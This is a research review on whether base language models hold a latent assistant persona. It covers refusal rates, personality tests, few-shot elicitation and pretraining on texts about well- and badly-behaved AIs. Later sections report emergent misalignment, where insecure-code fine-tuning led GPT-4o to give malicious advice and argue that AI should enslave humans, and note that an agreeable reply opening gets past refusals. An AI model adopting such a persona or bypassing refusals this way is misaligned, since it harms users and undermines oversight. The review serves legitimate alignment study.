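"Vintage" language models come close to this by training only on old documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text, and they offer it for controlled comparisons (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of historical text with a cutoff of 1913.

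If the filtering worked, these models can't have copied ChatGPT during pretraining. Talkie's filtering was imperfect, since the model can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. The difference in training data is a bigger problem. A model with a 1930 cutoff shares almost none of its data with its twin, and errors in scanned books also slow its learning. If it makes a poor assistant, the lack of chatbot text is therefore only one possible reason. The later, conversational version of talkie is less useful here because Levine and colleagues used Claude models to train it, and an earlier version wrote in lists after that training.

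Tice and colleagues compared more closely matched models. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the same web collection with and without text about AI, replacing the removed documents with others from the collection. Their filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Because it targeted all discussion of AI, including fiction about villainous robots, the experiment can't separate the effect of transcripts from that of stories. A filter based on AI-related terms can also miss text that a chatbot wrote about another subject, such as gardening. A sharper experiment would remove only transcripts from one model's data and only discussion of AI from another's.

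This comparison mainly shows where an assistant persona comes from. If the assistant voice disappears when chatbot transcripts are removed from the training data, models must have learned it from those transcripts, but it could still have become a default in the models trained on them. To test for that, researchers would have to vary the amount of chatbot text and check whether the assistant voice appears without cues more often than expected from its share of the data.

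Minder and colleagues' planted persona could also be used to check these tests, because the researchers know it is there. They put a special marker before each of the persona's reflections but did not train the model to predict the marker, so the model learned what to write after the marker but was not directly trained on when to introduce a reflection. A good test of shared representation should detect this persona, while a test for defaults should detect it only if it has spread to text without the marker.

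### Persona privilege and dominance

Researchers who ask whether language models could have minds call it "persona privilege" when a model treats the assistant differently from other personas in any way. They call it "dominance" only when the assistant spreads through the model more broadly or crowds out the model's ability to play comparable characters. The last four kinds in this table are forms of dominance.

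| Kind of privilege | What it would look like | Can we test a base model for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit distortion | Next-token probabilities have an unusual shape in the assistant's text, such as very few likely options | Yes, against other formulaic text |
| Trait stability | The assistant drifts less than other characters | Yes, with contrary cues |
| Prior support | Other characters need longer prompts to be equally precise | Yes, by shortening the prompts |
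| Dedicated mechanisms | Parts of the network serve the assistant in particular | Yes, by disabling those parts |
| Restricted repression | The network suppresses other mechanisms, such as those that cause drift, while the assistant speaks | Only after finding those mechanisms |
| Overgeneralization | The assistant's habits appear in unrelated text | Yes, if we know the training data |
| Vestigial regression | The model becomes bad at writing other speakers | Only against an earlier checkpoint |
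| Resource monopolization | The model works on the assistant's reply while processing other text | Yes, by reading internal activity |
| Agentic spillovers | The assistant's aims affect what other speakers say | Yes, with the coin-flip test |

These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in what they would show about a base model. Logit distortion is weak evidence, since legal boilerplate is also highly predictable and isn't taken as a sign of a lawyer persona. Prior support may only reflect how common chatbots are. Trait stability, overgeneralization and agentic spillovers bear directly on the claim that the assistant is the default persona, as long as the experimenter has a baseline. Dedicated mechanisms would show more than shared representation, because a structure that the assistant shares with librarians isn't dedicated to it.

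### What each claim predicts

The predictions below assume the comparison characters are equally common in the training data. "Capacity only" means the model can play an assistant but has no single structure for it.

| Test on a base model | Capacity only | Shared representation without a default | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt announces an AI assistant | Assistant voice | Assistant voice | Assistant voice |
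| No prompt, many samples | Assistant appears at its share of the training data | Same | Assistant appears more often |
| Contrary cues | Assistant fades like a nurse or a pirate | Same | Assistant fades more slowly |
| Steering a story with a direction found in chats | No reliable assistant traits | Assistant traits appear | Assistant traits probably appear |
| Coin flip in the user's turn | Even | Even | Leans towards the assistant's preference |

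The entry for steering under "Default" is only probable because a default doesn't have to depend on one structure. A model could overuse bullet points, disclaimers and offers of help as separate habits that together look like a character. The top row describes the most common demonstration of an assistant in a base model, but that demonstration doesn't help distinguish between the claims.

### Is the dispute only about words?

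For the capacity claim, "can play an assistant" and "contains an assistant" seem to be two descriptions of the same thing. Someone who can do a Scottish accent has that accent available, and it matters little whether we say it was in them all along. If the two sides agreed on everything a model would do in every context, and on how it did it, they would only have the word "persona" left to argue about.

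A base model might merely be able to write like an assistant, or it might tend to do so by default. One way to test this is to give it the first half of a letter from a ship's captain in 1850. If the model has only the capacity, it should end the letter with an offer of further help about as rarely as real letters of that kind do. If it has a default, such endings should be noticeably more common than that, and more common than equally misplaced lines that sound like a nurse. The difference would matter to an auditor because a default could affect text that has nothing to do with chatbots.

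The dispute can become one about words again if either side adjusts its theory after seeing the results. A supporter of the simulation account could attribute any excess over the baseline to a strong expectation of chatbot transcripts. Marks and colleagues note that the coin-flip result is compatible even with the view of a post-trained network as a neutral simulator, if the assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, which they call "persona leakage". To prevent this, both sides would have to agree on the baseline and say how large an excess would change their minds before the experiment is run.

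A similar problem arises once researchers have found a default. Nguyen gives two readings of the coin-flip result in post-trained models, and the existing results fit both. The assistant may still be a character whose influence now reaches beyond its own turns, or training may have given the predictor itself preferences, so that character and predictor are no longer separable. Nguyen proposes repeating the test on models trained to play other coherent characters, to see whether the bias changes with the character.

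## Which prompts and training data bring out the assistant voice

A base model's assistant voice broadly gets stronger as the prompt goes from almost nothing, to a bare question, to a dialogue with labelled speakers. The simulation account predicts this order, since each prompt makes it more likely than the last that the text is a chatbot transcript. But the behaviour of post-trained chatbots also depends on the prompt's layout, so this pattern alone isn't enough to determine whether a base model has a persona.

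### Text without a chat layout

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from sixteen post-trained models. They prompted the models with 36 openings that name no topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, and left out the chat template. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, mostly continued with programming (27%) and mathematics (25%). Llama models most often wrote literary text, Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, more than any other family. When the same openings came inside a chat template, the models often briefly asked what the user wanted.

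Kwon and Zou sorted the texts by topic, not voice, so their figures don't measure how often the models wrote in an assistant's voice. Some texts did show traces of that voice. When Qwen models got stuck repeating a phrase, it was often a chatbot's phrase such as "let me know". In one text, GPT-OSS works through a programming contest problem, considers an alternative and drafts a plan, which looks a lot like the private reasoning a chatbot produces before it replies.

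Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a cat poem as if the request were part of a notebook. It closed the quotation marks after the request and filled in the file's metadata, including the Python version number. According to Marks and colleagues, post-trained models usually write text very similar to that of base models when they write outside dialogues.

Even in the chat format, a model doesn't always reply as an assistant. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a user message containing only the word "prompt" in curly braces, which programmers use as a placeholder. The model continued with Python code for a program that calls Anthropic's models. Such programs contain the same speaker labels as a real chat, so the text before the reply could have come from either one. A chatbot asked to repeat one word many times can also end up producing what looks like training data.

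Developers had trained these models to play an assistant, and the assistant voice still disappeared. Its disappearance from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the base model has no persona. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the voice disappears under a notebook-like prompt 95% of the time in models with an assistant persona and 99% of the time in models without one. Seeing it disappear would then multiply the odds of a persona by 0.96, barely changing them.

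The disappearance counts against the strongest version of the default claim, that the assistant appears whatever the text looks like. But that claim would be false of Claude Opus 4.6 too. Even a well-developed persona can evidently be tied to a format, so an experimenter who looks only at unformatted text may miss it. The notebook is also a single sample from a single prompt, and Marks and colleagues mention rarer cases in which the assistant's traits do appear outside a dialogue.

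### A bare question

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) separated the effect of the chat template from that of post-training. It compared eight base models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, which were run both with and without a template. Each model answered 40 prompts ten times per condition. Some prompts asked the model about itself, some gave it no task, and some were factual questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the 9,600 replies, rating self-reference from 0 to 2.

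| Measure | Base model, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", when asked about itself | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Self-reference, when asked about itself | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Self-reference, when given no task | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Self-reference, on factual questions | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Post-training added 24 percentage points to the rate of disclaimers, and the chat template added another 17. When the prompt gave no task, almost all of the rise in self-reference came from the template. A post-trained model given plain text scored 0.09, much closer to its base model's score than to its own score with the chat template. Maczan did not run the base models in a dialogue layout, so we can't tell how much speaker labels alone would have changed their scores.

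The prompts and training data help explain the 12% for base models. One prompt was "Describe what is happening computationally as you generate this response", which strongly implies that an AI will answer. All eight base models also came out after ChatGPT and could have learned the disclaimer from its replies. The assistant voice may still have been present in answers to factual questions, despite their near-zero scores, because a model can explain a combustion engine exactly as a chatbot would without mentioning itself.

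### Personality questionnaires

A persona should have fairly steady traits, so psychologists' questionnaires are an obvious way to test for one. Researchers were giving them to language models before ChatGPT. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) used a 50-item test of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), reworded as sentences for BERT and GPT-2 to complete. The models' scores changed with the context placed before the items. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) measured the same traits in models and in their training datasets.

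Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave Big Five and self-control questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions. They collected 27 answers to each item by combining three system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), three temperature settings and three runs. The base models' scores varied more than the post-trained models' on every trait except agreeableness. It is unclear how much post-training reduced the variability, because the paper's introduction gives 40–45% and a figure caption gives 60–66%.

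The base models' traits were also less consistently related to each other. In the post-trained models, all five personality traits predicted self-control, mostly in the directions found in research on people, while in the base models only conscientiousness and agreeableness did.

We would expect this if a base model answers as a different person each time. Anybody might fill in a questionnaire, so the pooled answers would vary even if each imagined person were consistent. But post-training also tends to make a model's output less varied in general, so steadier answers needn't mean that a persona has formed. A fairer test would be to tell the base model that an AI assistant is filling in the questionnaire, then that a nurse is, and compare how much the answers vary in each case.

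Personality questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour even in chatbots. Han and colleagues checked whether the post-trained models' reported traits predicted their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, honesty, social bias and conformity. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, roughly what chance would produce. A base model could therefore act consistently as an assistant and still give erratic answers about its personality, or give consistent answers without acting consistently.

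### Refusals in a labelled dialogue

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, a recognisable chatbot behaviour that researchers commonly assumed models learn only in post-training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions in a layout that separates the speakers. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones.

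Later work found the same behaviour in newer models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones after a plain "User" label, and sampled eight replies to each. It refused 56% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. About 27% of its replies to the unsafe requests contained harmful material, and the remaining sixth were neither refusals nor harmful. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models with no post-training refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. The studies used different requests and scoring methods, so the exact rates can't be compared, but refusal in base models is clearly not limited to the three that Kissane and colleagues chose.

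All of these refusals come from prompts that ask for a reply to a request, and most of those prompts label the speaker as an assistant, so the refusals are relevant only to the capacity claim.

### Does refusing take a character?

A refusal could come from a character who objects to harm, or from a learned habit of following certain requests with certain words. Even if it is a habit, it depends on what the request means. Wang and colleagues used safe requests worded to resemble harmful ones. In eight tries, Olmo 3 never refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, and it always refused to help with a massacre.

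But small changes to the start of the reply greatly changed how often the model refused. When Wang and colleagues started the reply with "I'm sorry", the model refused 99% of the unsafe requests but also 89% of the safe ones, and it refused the Python question seven times out of eight. An agreeable opening cut refusals of unsafe requests to 18%. With one opening word, replacing the space before it with a paragraph break raised refusals from 38% to 82%.

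A paragraph break doesn't change anyone's scruples, but it may distinguish one kind of document from another in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity at the end of each opening with its activity on training documents. With the paragraph break, all the closest matches were reasoning traces, texts in which a model thinks a request through before answering, but with the space, only a quarter were. In two Qwen3 base models, the version with the paragraph break made refusals rarer, so the effect doesn't come from the opening's meaning.

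The same researchers showed directly that training data can give a word this kind of effect, though in mathematics rather than refusal. The word "okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining data. The researchers replaced it with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mixture and repeated midtraining. When they started the model's replies with "Chicken", it solved 37% of the problems in a mathematics test. With the same opening, a model trained on the unedited data solved 2% and in one case invented a problem about chicken nuggets.

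These results favour the view that base models imitate a kind of text they have learned, but they don't rule out an assistant persona. An agreeable opening also gets past the refusals of post-trained chatbots, which are the models most likely to have such a persona.

*SafeEvo* isolates a "refusal circuit" in each base model, containing less than 1% of the parameters. In a new test, the circuit alone refused every harmful query, while the rest of the network refused none. A behaviour that can be separated this completely looks more like an independent habit than part of a personality. Researchers could test this by removing the circuit and checking whether the polite tone and offers of further help remain.

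Another good test would be to change the speaker's label. A commenter on Kissane and colleagues' post suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". If refusals dropped when the label changed, the model would be using what it had learned about such speakers, not just responding to the request.

Another comment there reports a similar result for Pythia 12B, an older base model. With plain speaker labels, it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also described a helpful, detailed and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although the description doesn't mention refusing. This suggests the model drew conclusions about the speaker. But many of the replies were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the speaker claims not to understand or to be unable to do the task. Part of the rise may therefore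 come from a weak model imitating a polite but incompetent machine.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The biggest problem with all these tests is that a base model trained on text written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may refuse only because its training data includes chatbot refusals.

Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B because its web data all predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, so the behaviour can't depend entirely on copied chatbot text. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. The two newer base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, often refused much as a chatbot would.

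| Base model | Training data | Prompt | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Before ChatGPT | Speaker labels | 13% |
| Pythia 12B | Before ChatGPT | Labels and a description of the assistant | 100% |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Before ChatGPT | Speaker labels | About half |
| Olmo 3 7B | Includes later text | Speaker labels | 56% |

The tendency to refuse thus seems to predate ChatGPT, while the familiar way of refusing seems to be newer. Older text has many examples of people, such as librarians and forum moderators, turning down requests, and a model could have combined these into an assistant that refuses. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, which could explain some of the difference in style. But confusion can't explain most of its refusals, because the 3% refusal rate for harmless requests is an average over three models, so LLaMA 1 can't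 have refused more than about 10% of them.

Pythia's refusals are harder to explain. A commenter searched the Pile, the public text collection used to train Pythia, and found no examples of refusals in that style. If the search was thorough, the model must have pieced them together from other material.

Some chatbot text leaks into pretraining data from the web, and developers add some on purpose. Readers of Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Qwen2's developers had put instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into its pretraining data, and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered out "unwanted or unsafe utterances", which could make refusals more likely by removing examples of compliance. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns seriously harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant tells a user why the request is inappropriate. *Beyond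 Safe Data* (2026) adds safety reflections to the pretraining text. Attacks on its base model succeeded 2.9% of the time, or 1.0% in one variant, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model.

If developers put an assistant into a model's pretraining data, that assistant can't show whether ordinary text produces one, and neither can the persona that Minder and colleagues planted. Even published training data contains chatbot text. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from the sources of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data that have paragraphs opening with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI".

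### Adding text about good and bad AIs

The matched models that Tice and colleagues trained allow a cleaner comparison than one between old and new base models. Besides the pair trained with and without ordinary discussion of AI, they trained two models on extra synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. One set of documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving well. The documents included research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction.

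The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had based the synthetic documents on some of the test questions and held out the rest. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training data | Questions behind the documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
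| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is the clearest evidence that a base model's assistant gets some of its character from what people write about AI. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that carried over to situations they didn't cover, while documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect that didn't carry over. Both models were trained on a lot of extra chatbot prose, because post-trained chatbots wrote the documents, so that can't explain the gap between 51% and 9%.

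A model guessing between two options would score about 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% could come from a model that has learned little about how an AI assistant would behave, or from one that predicts good conduct in some situations and bad conduct in others. Either explanation accounts for the scores without a villainous character in the base model. Only the model with well-behaved AIs in its training data made strong, consistent predictions about how an assistant would behave.

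That expectation may also cover less than a full character. Tice and colleagues gave the base models a personality test of about eight thousand multiple-choice questions, again addressed to an AI. Scores on the Big Five traits hardly differed between the models. Training on text about well-behaved AIs did lower scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy. Oddly, the lowest scores for such traits came from a model trained on text about badly behaved AIs, with ordinary text about AI removed. The model trained without any text about AI stayed closest to chance on the Big Five, which suggests that it had learned little about what an AI's personality should be.

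The researchers also rewrote public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include kind and dependable AI companions, and midtrained another model on them. These stories improved its choices much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did. The base model may have learned what AIs do when somebody threatens to shut them down or offers them power, rather than that AIs are good in general. If it had learned the more general lesson, the stories about kind companions should have helped more.

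In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about a character with an invented name, then told the model it was that character. This model chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. The researchers had also removed text about AI from the story-trained model's data, which may account for part of the improvement. Still, the result is weak evidence that pretraining can shape how a model behaves as other characters, not just as the assistant.

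The differences partly survived post-training, which used the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO for all four main models. Afterwards, when the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs was slightly worse than the ordinary one before post-training but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier for post-training to remove.

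The experiment doesn't test the assistant voice itself, because the models chose between prepared answers and every prompt told them that they were an AI. The researchers also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. They have released the models, so others could give them prompts that don't mention AI, such as half a letter or the start of a short story. If the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs also wrote more scrupulous human characters, the added text would have changed more than its representation of an assistant.

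## How little prompting or tuning makes an assistant

Tice and colleagues changed a base model's assistant by changing the model's pretraining data. Other researchers left pretraining alone and tested how little prompting or training it takes to turn a finished base model into a usable assistant. A few examples are often enough, which is the best behavioural argument for a latent persona. Three sample replies can't cover how an assistant should handle a bereaved user, a tax question and a request for poison. If a base model handles all of these well after three examples, most of the assistant must already have been in the model.

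### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and replies, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with replies from chatbots available in April 2023. The workers rated the model's reply as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues explained this with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with users.

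The web data for this family of models predates ChatGPT, so the base model can't have learned the assistant persona from ChatGPT's replies. But a thousand examples can convey a lot about a character. They total about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, and the researchers selected and edited them to sound like a helpful AI assistant.

The trained model didn't always sound like an AI. When a user asked what to slip into a barking dog's food, it replied that it had used Benadryl on dogs before and gave guidelines, as someone on a pet forum might. A single reply is weak evidence, but it suggests that training had brought out the persona of a helpful person from the web rather than a finished AI assistant.

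The model also struggled with longer conversations, which its training examples did not include. In six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model had learned to converse in pretraining, but the first thousand examples had not brought out an assistant that could reliably keep up a conversation.

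### Three examples in a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got similar results without training. Their 671-word prompt, URIAL, describes an AI assistant and includes three sample exchanges. They tested it on 1,000 requests and had OpenAI's models score the replies from 1 to 5 for safety and five other qualities.

| Llama-2-70B | Average score | Safety |
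|---|---|---|
| Base model, request in a simple template | 3.33 | 1.50 |
| Base model, URIAL with one example | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Chat version | 4.67 | 5.00 |

The single example in the second row is about renewable energy, yet the safety score rose almost to the chat version's level. The base model may have inferred a scrupulous character from very little, but it also had direct instructions. The description of the assistant, adapted from Llama 2's chat prompt, stresses social responsibility and the ability to refuse.

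URIAL did less well in later tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared several base models prompted with URIAL to their official chat versions. All but Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, which Lin and colleagues had used, did worse than the chat versions. The base models also did much worse on the user's second request than on the first, probably because URIAL has no example of a longer conversation. As with LIMA, the models did best at what the examples demonstrated. We would expect this of an imitator, but a model with a latent persona and limited skill could also do badly on a follow-up question.

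Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes a model's word choice. They took replies from chat models and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. For Llama-2-7B, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in stylistic words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

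This result shows that a base model can continue an assistant's reply, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would have started one or was already most of an assistant. At each position, the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far. After "Thank you for asking!", it already had strong evidence that it was continuing a chatbot's reply. The mixture formula therefore predicts that agreement will increase over the course of a reply, and it did.

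### Training data with no assistant in it

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed even more from the training examples. In one experiment, they trained two base models on LIMA's replies without the requests. In others, they trained them on requests and replies for a single narrow task, such as writing poems to a given title. They then compared each model's answers to general requests with those of a model trained on LIMA in the ordinary way. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

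| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's replies without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The poems are the best evidence here for something already present in the base model. They include Shakespeare and don't mention AI assistants, but a model trained on them will answer a question about American history in prose. Chatbot text hidden in the pretraining data is unlikely to explain the behavior of both models, since OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any instruction data.

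A base model seems able to match answers to requests before any tuning. Hewitt and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-2-7B a request along with the right reply and a good reply to a different request. It assigned the right reply a higher probability 80% of the time, slightly more often than the model they had trained on LIMA. A librarian, a nurse and a forum regular all give answers that fit the question, so this ability doesn't require an assistant persona.

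They also got a win rate of 24.4% from Llama-2-7B without training it, using three hand-written rules. The rules made the reply more likely to end as it got longer, penalised repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words throughout. One of those words was "I", which they made much less likely because the base model often used it to begin a mistaken refusal. The resulting model hardly ever says "I", yet it follows instructions about as well as a model trained on poems. Win rates measure the quality of the answers, so they are little evidence of whether an assistant persona is giving them.

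The model trained on chess was the exception, and it answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games open in so few ways. The prompts may also matter, since those in the chess data were pairs of player ratings, which look less like requests than anything in the other datasets. If so, the other models' general answers depend on training examples in which a request is fulfilled.

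### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The simulation account can explain why so few examples are needed. In the persona selection model, each training reply counts as evidence about the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter idea, that fine-tuning as a whole works roughly like conditioning a probability distribution on that evidence. The probability that a base model gives to a reply is again a sum over the characters c who might be speaking:

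P(reply) = sum over c of P(c) × P(reply | c)

Training raises P(reply), and one way to do this is to give more weight to the characters who were likely to write it. If the model turns a numerical score for each character into these weights in the standard way, a small training step changes each score in proportion to

P(c | reply) − P(c)

Each reply raises a character's score if it is evidence for that character and lowers it if it is evidence against. Over many replies, this moves the model towards the characters who would have written all of them. No example has to describe the whole character, because the model already predicts what else such a person would say.

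Training can also raise P(reply) by changing the other factor, P(reply | c), which means teaching a character to say something new. Both changes lower the loss, so we can't tell from a better score after training which one occurred. Training also doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Zhou and colleagues went through their thousand examples up to ten times before choosing a version of the model, while Bayes' rule would count each example once. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the idea is too strong, partly because some internal features appear only after post-training.

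### How insecure code can suggest a villain

The insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues cite comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). After the training, GPT-4o began to give malicious advice and argue that AI should enslave humans. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 6,000 training replies contained only code. The trained model gave misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before training. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%.

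The model may have inferred malice rather than carelessness because every example had a security hole. To use invented numbers, a competent programmer might leave a hole in 2% of programs, a careless one in 30% and a saboteur in 80%.

| Insecure programs in a row | Competent | Careless | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

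Carelessness easily explains one insecure program but not an unbroken run of them, so a run suggests that the writer is sabotaging the user. It wouldn't suggest this if the user had asked for insecure programs.

Applied strictly, though, the same calculation would make it nearly certain after 6,000 examples that the speaker is a saboteur, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. Perhaps the model learned about a character who is malicious mainly when writing code. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for answers in a code-like format. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model did well on the standard questions but still occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data. This character seems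 to be partly tied to a kind of document, as the assistant is in post-trained models.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that strengthening a broad tendency is easier in training than learning a narrow exception. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment limited to the training task, and has a lower loss. The two explanations are compatible, since a broad tendency could be how the network represents a malicious character.

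Betley and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same insecure code. It answered every question with code, even questions about its views, so the researchers had to place each question inside a program for a web app. The model then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier post-training. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers, such as a script that displays "join my cult", could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

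If the Qwen2.5-Coder base model had contained an assistant that was easy to bring out, training on 6,000 replies to users' requests should have brought it out. The Llama-2 model that Hewitt and colleagues trained on 374 short Python programs did give ordinary answers to other requests. Possible reasons for the difference include Qwen2.5-Coder's specialisation in code and its sixteen times as many training examples, all of which were evidence that replies in this kind of document consist of code. Whatever the reason, training on a narrow task doesn't reliably produce a conversational assistant.

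### How many examples would a pirate need?

Getting an assistant from a few examples establishes the capacity claim, but a pirate may be just as easy to get. If fine-tuning and prompting work roughly like conditioning, the number of examples needed to reach even odds on a character is

number of examples = log(initial odds against the character) / log(likelihood ratio per example)

Suppose the initial odds are 1,000 to 1 against an assistant and 100,000 to 1 against a pirate, and that each sample reply is four times more likely to come from the intended character than from anyone else. The odds then favour the assistant after five examples and the pirate after nine, so a hundredfold difference in how strongly the model expects the two characters adds only four examples. Since pirates are easy to recognise, each of their replies might instead be 32 times more likely to come from a pirate,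 and then four examples would be enough. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how prominent a character is in the base model.

Experimenters could compare the assistant with equally common and recognisable characters by giving the model one, two, four or eight sample replies from each and counting how often it answers new questions in character. If the assistant consistently needed fewer examples, that would be evidence that it has special standing.

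The experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues don't include this comparison, because they measure how well a model serves as an assistant. The narrow tasks come closest. A model trained on poems doesn't become a poet who answers everything in verse, but few people on the web answer ordinary questions that way, so such a character would have been very unlikely to begin with. One response from LIMA also hints that other characters come easily. Its training data had no stand-up comedy, but when a user asked for a routine in the style of George Carlin, the model introduced itself as Carlin and began complaining about the electricity company. However, it had already learned to follow requests.

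Counting bits of information would be more precise than counting examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a suitable measure:

excess description length = sum over examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final model's average loss on new examples)

If a model's losses on four successive replies are 300, 260, 245 and 240 bits, and the trained model averages 240 on new replies, the excess over 240 adds up to 60 + 20 + 5 + 0 = 85 bits. This sum estimates how much the model had to learn from the examples that also helps it predict new ones. Comparing the sums for assistants, nurses and pirates would show which character the base model was already closest to playing. The losses on early examples would need careful interpretation, because the model also learns the format from those examples.

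### New skills and new characters

Researchers developed this measure for a wider debate about whether post-training teaches models anything new. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it is often safer to assume a model has already seen a skill in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviours that were already latent. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* supports this view. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. According to *Bits That Count*, whose tests included instruction following, a few bits of information from a single example can bring out much of an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes orders of magnitude more.

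But post-training can also teach models new skills. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles, apparently from scratch. They also cite contrary evidence from a study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. Model size also matters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 worked examples of reasoning greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter model but did little for versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and sometimes made them worse. All three had already been post-trained, but the result shows that the number of examples needed depends partly on the model's ability.

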